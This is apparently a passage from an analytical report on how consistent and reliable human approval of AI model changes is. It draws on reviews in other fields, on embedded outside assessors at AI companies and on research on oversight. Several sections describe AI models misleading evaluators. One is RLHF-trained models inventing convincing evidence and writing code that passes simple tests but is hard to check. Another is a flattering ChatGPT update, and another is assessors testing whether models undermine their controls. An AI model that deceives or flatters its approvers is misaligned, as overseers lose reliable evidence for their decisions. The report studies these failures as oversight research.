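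Reviewers may also catch the planted cases and still miss real threats that look different. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover investigators had got mock weapons or explosives past American airport checkpoints in 67 of 70 attempts, when screeners were already seeing planted images. The investigators tested the whole checkpoint, including searches of people, while the images test only how well someone reads an X-ray. A company can likewise plant only the kinds of harm it has thought of, and before April 2025 OpenAI might not have thought to plant a flattering model.

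### Routine duplicate reviews

A company can also regularly repeat some decisions blind. England's Health Research Authority runs its Shared Ethical Debates a few times a year, shares the results with committees and uses the results to plan training.

Early estimates of disagreement are rough. If two groups disagree on 20 of the first 100 changes, the 95% confidence interval for their disagreement rate runs from about 13% to 29%.

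Duplicates can also help estimate how many harmful changes both groups missed. Suppose the first group stops 12 changes later confirmed as harmful, the second stops 10, and six are on both lists. The second group caught half of the first group's 12, so its 10 are probably about half of the total, which would be 20. Together the groups found 16, so both missed about four. Software engineers use this method, called capture-recapture, to estimate how many defects remain after an inspection.

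The estimate will be too low if reviewers share a blind spot, because changes that nobody can recognise as harmful never appear on either list. Planted cases can reveal some of these blind spots, which is a good reason to use both methods.

### External change approval boards

Many companies send software changes to a change approval board, whose members did not work on them. DORA, a research programme at Google that surveys software professionals, examined this practice in *Accelerate* (2019). According to a passage quoted by the software company Redgate, the researchers tested whether more formal approval was linked to fewer failed changes and "found no evidence to support this hypothesis".

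Researchers found that requiring more approvals was associated with slower releases, larger batches of changes and more failures. Cambridge Network (2019) summarises the finding by saying that requiring approval from an external board or a senior employee negatively affects software delivery.

A review could make things worse by causing changes to be released in batches. If each change has a 1% chance of being faulty and a board meets once a month to approve 40 of them for release together, the release has a 33% chance of containing at least one fault. Releasing the 40 changes separately would produce just as many faults on average, but engineers would know which change to check and could withdraw it without the other 39.

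The survey cannot show that the boards caused the failures. Respondents described their own organisations at one point in time, and a company may set up a board because its changes keep failing. A bank also has more reason than a small website to require formal approval, and its systems may be harder to change. The finding is better evidence that boards don't guarantee safety than that abolishing them would improve it.

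Later evidence is more about the size of changes than about approval boards. DORA's 2024 report estimated that a 25% increase in AI use was associated with a 7.2% fall in the stability of software releases, and suggested that AI had led developers to make larger changes. The estimate is also a correlation from a survey.

In *Streamlining change approval*, DORA recommends that colleagues review changes during development, with automated checks to catch bad ones. Colleagues know the code better than an approval board does, but they are more likely to share the author's assumptions. For changes that could cause severe harm, a company might reasonably keep an outside approver but have that person decide on each change as it arrives instead of in batches.

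### Approving a range of changes in advance

The FDA, which reviews medical devices as well as drugs, has another way to avoid approving every change separately. Developers of AI devices often want to retrain them, and a significant change normally needs a new review. A law passed in December 2022 lets the agency approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with the device, and the developer may then make the changes in the plan without another review.

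Under the FDA's guidance for AI devices, finalised in December 2024, a plan for future changes should list the changes, describe how they will be made and tested, and assess their benefits and risks, including their combined effect. For software that detects bleeding in brain scans, a plan might allow retraining on images from new scanners if the updated version still finds at least 95% of the bleeds in a test set. Extending the software to detect tumours would fall outside the plan because it would be a new use.

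The FDA agrees to the pass mark before anyone knows the score, so the developer can't lower it later to get a favourite update approved. A version that finds 94% of the bleeds fails. In Liang's experiments, by contrast, students could excuse a near miss because nothing enforced the limit. The agency also makes one careful decision instead of what might be dozens of hurried ones, but wrongly approving a plan could let through many bad changes.

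The developer runs the tests, so it can keep retraining and retesting until a version passes. If each inadequate version has a 5% chance of passing by luck, there is a 64% chance that at least one of 20 will pass. The guidance asks developers to keep test data separate from training data, but repeated attempts on the same test can still produce a lucky pass. A plan could limit the number of attempts or require new test data for each one.

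The law also guards against gradual drift. Many devices reach the market because their makers show they are equivalent to an existing device. If that existing device has a change plan, the comparison must be with the version the FDA authorised, not one its developer has since altered. NASA's reviewers had no such fixed reference and compared each damaged O-ring with the last one they had accepted.

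No published study appears to compare the rate of harmful changes under these plans with the rate among individually reviewed changes. The plans suit devices with a narrow task and a measurable right answer, because whoever writes a plan has to know in advance which tests matter.

### Outside assessors at Anthropic

In September 2026, leaders of AI companies promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies with access similar to an employee's. Anthropic announced the first such arrangement in October, in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Six people from METR would work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic cannot veto their conclusions, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (2026), but it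 can require them to remove certain sensitive information.

METR published two reports in November that show the value and limits of deep access. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that Anthropic's models of 15 July had posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought they might plausibly have already crossed the company's early warning threshold. Approvers need to hear this kind of disagreement, but METR published it almost four months after 15 July.

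The other report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and said it did so to keep confidential information from helping other developers. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to explain which important evidence was missing.

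Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgement on much of the report. METR also wrote that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. A second group of experts might have reached a different view, but they can't repeat the assessment without that evidence.

### Outside assessors at OpenAI

In *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, OpenAI described the four organisations it chose in November: METR, Apollo Research, the nonprofit laboratory Transluce, and Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of AI models. Their agreements are narrower. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix any problems before assessors published them.

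Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes the terms, under which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can publish what it learns from talking to employees only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

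This last rule could greatly affect evidence about pressure on reviewers. A survey of Boeing employees who checked designs for the government showed how many had felt undue pressure. An assessor at OpenAI who heard similar complaints might have no documents to prove them.

Transluce has six weeks to examine OpenAI's tests for problems such as deception. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* states that Transluce's access is not comparable to an employee's. OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access, but Transluce takes no payment and will report which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce is not allowed to publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. OpenAI may still have to decide whether to release those models, so the public will not see the findings while they could influence that decision.

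*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (NPR, 2026) reports critics' complaint that OpenAI had promised more. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, objected that assessors could not read the company's internal messages and that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for such assessments and that it expects to deepen its relationships with the assessors. Mowshowitz welcomed the choice of assessors but agreed that the arrangement was less than OpenAI had promised.

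Assessors also depend on the companies for access, so those who expect to ask for more next year have a reason to be tactful, even without pressure from the companies. METR acknowledged in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covered Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, that its need for good working relationships had influenced how it designed the exercise.

None of these agreements appears to give assessors a vote on whether a model goes ahead, so they can reduce false approvals only by persuading a decision-maker. Apollo's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that such work may achieve little if decision-makers give its findings little weight. Transluce's complete findings, including those on internal models, go directly to the board's Safety and Security Committee, which can delay a major release.

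## Whether evidence from other fields applies to AI changes

No AI company appears to have had two groups decide independently on the same release, so any estimate of how consistent such decisions are has to come from other fields. The inference has three premises:

1. Expert gates in other fields are only moderately consistent on contested cases.
2. Gates for AI changes share the causes of this inconsistency.
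3. Nothing about AI changes makes up for it.

Two competent groups would often reach different decisions about a contested AI change if groups in other fields often disagree, AI changes share the causes of that disagreement, and nothing about AI changes compensates for those causes. There is good evidence for the first condition. Twelve British ethics committees split nine to three over the same trial, and agreement between NeurIPS committees had a kappa of only about a third. It is less clear whether the other two conditions hold.

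### Whether the causes are the same

Reviewers in other fields differ from one another in which problems they notice, how much evidence they require, and how they weigh risks and benefits. People who review AI changes probably differ in the same ways, but most of the available data come from code review.

*Code Reviews with Divergent Review Scores* (Hirao, McIntosh and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49,694 reviews from the open-source projects OpenStack and Qt, where several people can score the same patch. Between 15% and 37% of the patch revisions studied received both positive and negative scores. Reviewers could discuss a patch with each other, so this was not a blind comparison. Patches with equally strong positive and negative scores were still accepted 71% of the time, so many of these disagreements were probably about patches that needed more work rather than patches that should be rejected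 outright.

Agreement also seems to depend on how specific the question is. For *VeeReview* (2026), raters judged whether 25 pull requests matched each level of design work with suitable tests, and their kappa was only 0.154. In *Correct Code, Broken Contributions?* (2026), two raters used four specific questions to judge whether automated checks correctly encoded a software project's rules. They agreed on 141 of 150 verdicts, with a kappa of 0.72.

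Neither group was approving changes, and the two tasks differed in other ways. But the results suggest that reviewers of AI changes will disagree much less when a company can turn its criterion into an exact rule. This is possible for "no test may fail" but barely possible for "the remaining risk is acceptable".

### Testing a change before its release

An AI company can test a model on thousands of questions before deciding whether to approve it, while an ethics committee has to decide on a trial before it is run. This is probably the best reason to expect approval decisions to be more reliable for AI changes than in other fields.

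Tests also make changes easier for reviewers to check. Jarmak argues that skimming can be a rational choice when a careful check takes far more effort than clicking "approve". Jarmak cites five experiments by Vasconcelos and colleagues, in which people engaged more with the task when an AI's answers were easier to verify or the consequences of an error were more obvious.

Tests cover only what someone thought to test, as OpenAI learned from the update that made ChatGPT flatter users. Jarmak warns that AI-written tests can repeat the mistaken assumptions in the code they are supposed to check. A passed test can also speed up approval when the real risk is in something the test didn't cover.

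Testing also affects which changes need human judgement. If test results are enough to decide 90 out of 100 changes, reviewers must judge the ten for which the evidence is unclear or conflicting. Better tests would leave fewer changes to judge, but reviewers would not necessarily agree more about them.

### Gradual release and rollback

A company can release a change to a few users first and withdraw it if something goes wrong. This works well for common problems but less well for rare ones. Suppose users have 100 million conversations a day with a model, and the company uses a new version for 1% of them. If the new version causes serious harm in one conversation in 10,000, there will be about 100 cases a day, and the company will probably notice. If it causes serious harm in one conversation in 10 million, there is only about a 50% chance of seeing a case in the first week, but a full release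 would cause about ten a day.

Rollback reduces the damage from a false approval, but it does not help anyone judge a change correctly. It should make approvers more lenient. Suppose that rejecting a harmless change causes a loss of 10 and approving a harmful one causes a loss of 100. Approvers should then reject any change with more than about a 9% chance of being harmful. If fast rollback cuts the loss from a false approval to 20, they should accept a chance of up to 33%. A company with good rollback could therefore sensibly approve more harmful changes than a company without it, as long as the rollback does limit the damage.

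Some harms are permanent. OpenAI removed the flattering model about five days after the rollout began, but it could not undo what users had already done on the model's advice. A company also cannot take back leaked private data or instructions for an attack that someone has saved. If a model has written code or training data for its successor, its faults may remain in that code or data after the model is withdrawn.

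Publishing a model's weights is the clearest case of an irreversible approval. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) lists what a developer can no longer do with a downloaded copy, including monitor its use, revoke access and update its safeguards. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes a partial remedy of widening access in stages, for example to selected researchers first, but the last stage is still irreversible. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) argues that this irreversibility makes every action before release more important.

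### Fast feedback

An AI company can discover a faulty update in days, whereas conference organisers waited seven years to compare reviewers' scores with citations. Approvers who regularly learn how their decisions turned out should get better at making them.

Approvers will learn mainly about obvious faults in the changes they approved, and almost nothing about the good changes they rejected. Some harms, such as emotional dependence on a chatbot or code that nobody can maintain, take months to appear. If the feedback consists mostly of user ratings, approvers could learn to prefer models that flatter people.

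### Easy changes and shared standards

Most changes to AI systems may be easy to judge. *On the Use of Agentic Coding* (2025) found that open-source projects accepted 83.8% of pull requests written with AI agents and 91.0% of those written by people, mostly without revisions. Most rejections were for reasons related to the project, such as another developer having already made the same change, rather than flaws in the AI's code.

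An acceptance rate cannot show that these decisions were correct. The inference is only about contested changes, so it can hold even if most changes are easy. Suppose 90% of changes are easy, and two reviewers agree on 99% of those and 60% of the contested ones. They will agree on about 95% of all changes, but that figure alone does not show that they disagree on 40% of the contested ones.

A small team may also be more consistent than a group of strangers, because its members have the same training and have discussed earlier cases. Written criteria could make them more consistent still. But people who share standards may also share mistakes, as OpenAI's approvers probably did with the flattering update. Peer reviewers disagree partly because one finds a flaw that others miss, and a team whose members think alike is less likely to catch such flaws.

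### More changes and larger changes

Ethics committees may review a few studies at a meeting, but AI can produce changes much faster than people can check them. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a software company whose chief technology officer had told staff to double their output with AI. By April 2026, the company had 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025, but only 1.5 times as many reviewers.

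| Share of pull requests | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| At least one human review | 89% | 68% |
| Human review with a written comment | 39% | 21% |
| Automated AI review | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that reversed an earlier change fell slightly. Developers were also no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the two weeks after merging AI-written code. Perhaps the lost human reviews had caught few problems, or the AI reviews replaced them well. Losing them may also have done damage that these measures miss, since He and colleagues had no data on undetected defects, serious incidents or how easy the code was to maintain.

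Reviewers do not seem to trust code more because AI wrote it. In the survey by Rahman and colleagues, 65% of respondents said they initially trusted AI-written pull requests less than human-written ones, and 61% said they required more evidence before approving them. Their companion paper asked about code that had already passed its automated tests. For all eight types of change, respondents who became less willing to accept the code without an explanation when AI had written it outnumbered those who became more willing. The order and wording of the questions may have exaggerated the difference. But at the company He and colleagues studied, AI-written pull requests took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merging.

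The size of AI-written changes may be a bigger problem than the fact that AI wrote them. *The effect of complexity and provenance on code review decisions* (Singh and colleagues, 2026) found that code complexity had a clear effect on wrong approvals, but an AI label did not. At He and colleagues' company, the median AI-written pull request changed 66 lines, compared with 41 for the others. If larger changes are also more complex, AI could increase false approvals even among reviewers who distrust it.

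### Commercial stakes

Volunteer conference reviewers rarely gain much from accepting a paper, whereas AI companies employ their own approvers and earn money from what they release. At the company with the doubling target, management measured success by merged pull requests per engineer, so a reviewer who blocked one lowered that number.

Product development is a closer comparison for AI changes than ethics review is. Commercial pressure probably pushes all of a company's approvers towards saying yes, so they would agree more often but decide less accurately. People approving AI changes could therefore be more consistent than ethics committees and still let through more harmful changes. But companies also have reason to be cautious, because they can lose a great deal from a bad release, and Anthropic has delayed a model when no incident forced it to.

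### Models trained to win approval

Developers often train models to give answers that people rate highly, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). This might teach a model to make wrong answers more convincing. Grant applicants also learn what reviewers like, but no automated process adjusts them over thousands of attempts.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested this with two small models that are now long out of date. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five people had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Neither group knew whether the output came from before or after RLHF training.

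The researchers trained the question-answering model in two ways, one using a scoring model based on general preferences between chatbots and the other using a scoring model built for this task. They rewarded the programming model for passing the two simplest tests for each problem.

| Training | Wrong outputs people approved, before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Questions, general preferences | 46.7% | 70.2% |
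| Questions, task-specific scores | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Programming, simple tests | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The models barely improved at the tasks. After training, the question-answering model made up more convincing evidence, and the programming model wrote code that was harder to read but passed the evaluators' own simple tests. The students spent slightly longer on these programs than on the earlier ones but still made more mistakes.

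Later work casts serious doubt on these numbers. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the scoring models for the question task were not given the passages, so they could not tell which answers were right. The model in training was given passages cut so short that 86–88% of the questions were impossible to answer from them. It could learn to make its answers sound right, but it usually lacked the text it needed to learn to answer correctly.

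Chandna and colleagues repeated the training that used general preferences, but with full passages and a newer model. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72%, and they no longer found the model earning higher scores without becoming more accurate. They did not repeat the other two setups or the tests with people. They say the original researchers defended the limited information as a realistic part of the design but had not mentioned it in their paper.

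The 2024 figures are therefore a poor estimate of how much normal training misleads evaluators. The experiment is more informative about a model that can earn approval without being able to do the task. Approvers could face the same problem when a model attempts work that is too hard for it and hard for them to check.

Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk and say that training on users' feedback has caused it in real products. The update that made ChatGPT flatter users is probably one example. *Machine Bullshit* (2025) also found that RLHF increased evaluators' satisfaction and misleading language, such as unverified claims and true statements chosen to give a false impression. It did not test whether this made people approve more wrong answers. Still, when a model has been trained on people's ratings, a company should not rely on approval from similar people judging in the same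 way.

### Four kinds of change

The inference applies best to contested changes with vague criteria and permanent consequences. The last column of the table gives inferred ranges for how often two competent, independent groups would disagree on whether to approve each of four kinds of change. Nobody has measured these rates, and the true ones could easily fall outside the ranges.

| Change | Closest comparison | Likely source of disagreement | Error to fear most | Inferred disagreement |
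|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-line prompt edit | Code patches with several reviewers | Whether the edit needs testing | False approval, unless the edit is a repair | 5–20% |
| Routine training update | Conference papers sent to two committees | Testers' doubts against good numbers | False approval of a fault nobody measured | 10–25% |
| New frontier model near a danger threshold | Late product development gates | How strong the evidence of safety must be | False approval, especially if the weights become public | 20–45% |
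| Relaxed safeguard | Opt-out consent in the trial of premature babies | Blocked users against possible misuse | False approval that becomes the new normal | 15–40% |

The range for prompt edits is lower than the 15–37% in Hirao and colleagues' study because one line is quick to read and test. But one line can affect every conversation, and OpenAI concluded from its faulty update that there is "no such thing as a 'small' launch". A company can usually reverse a prompt edit quickly, which limits the harm if someone is monitoring its effects. If the edit fixes a fault that is already hurting users, wrongly rejecting it may be worse than wrongly approving it.

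An approver weighs test results and testers' impressions of a training update much as an area chair weighs reviews of a paper. The NeurIPS committees disagreed on about a quarter of papers. The inferred range of disagreement for training updates is mostly lower because many updates resemble earlier ones that worked well. Two groups of approvers might disagree much more often than that when test results are good but testers are uneasy.

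A new frontier model resembles a product at a late gate because the company has already spent heavily on it and may have a launch date. Research on those gates shows a bias towards continuing but provides little evidence about consistency. The inferred range therefore draws on the 41% disagreement between British ethics committees and the 46% between employees in Anthropic's survey. It applies only to models near a threshold, since groups should rarely disagree about a model that is clearly harmless. Leaders who all want to launch might also disagree less than this and all be wrong. The company could lose months of revenue by wrongly rejecting a model, but it can reconsider that decision later, which it cannot do once it has published the weights.

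Relaxing a safeguard is like replacing opt-in consent with opt-out consent, because both give up some protection for a practical benefit. The inferred range runs roughly from 17%, the rate of disagreement between the ethics committees if the researchers had conceded on consent, to 41%, the rate without that concession.

When a proposed change would relax a safeguard, a false rejection is unusually easy to notice, because legitimate users remain blocked and complain. A false approval may stay hidden, because people who misuse a model try not to be caught. Approvers will therefore hear more about safeguards that are too strict than about those that are too weak, and may keep relaxing safeguards a little at a time, as NASA did with its standard for O-rings.
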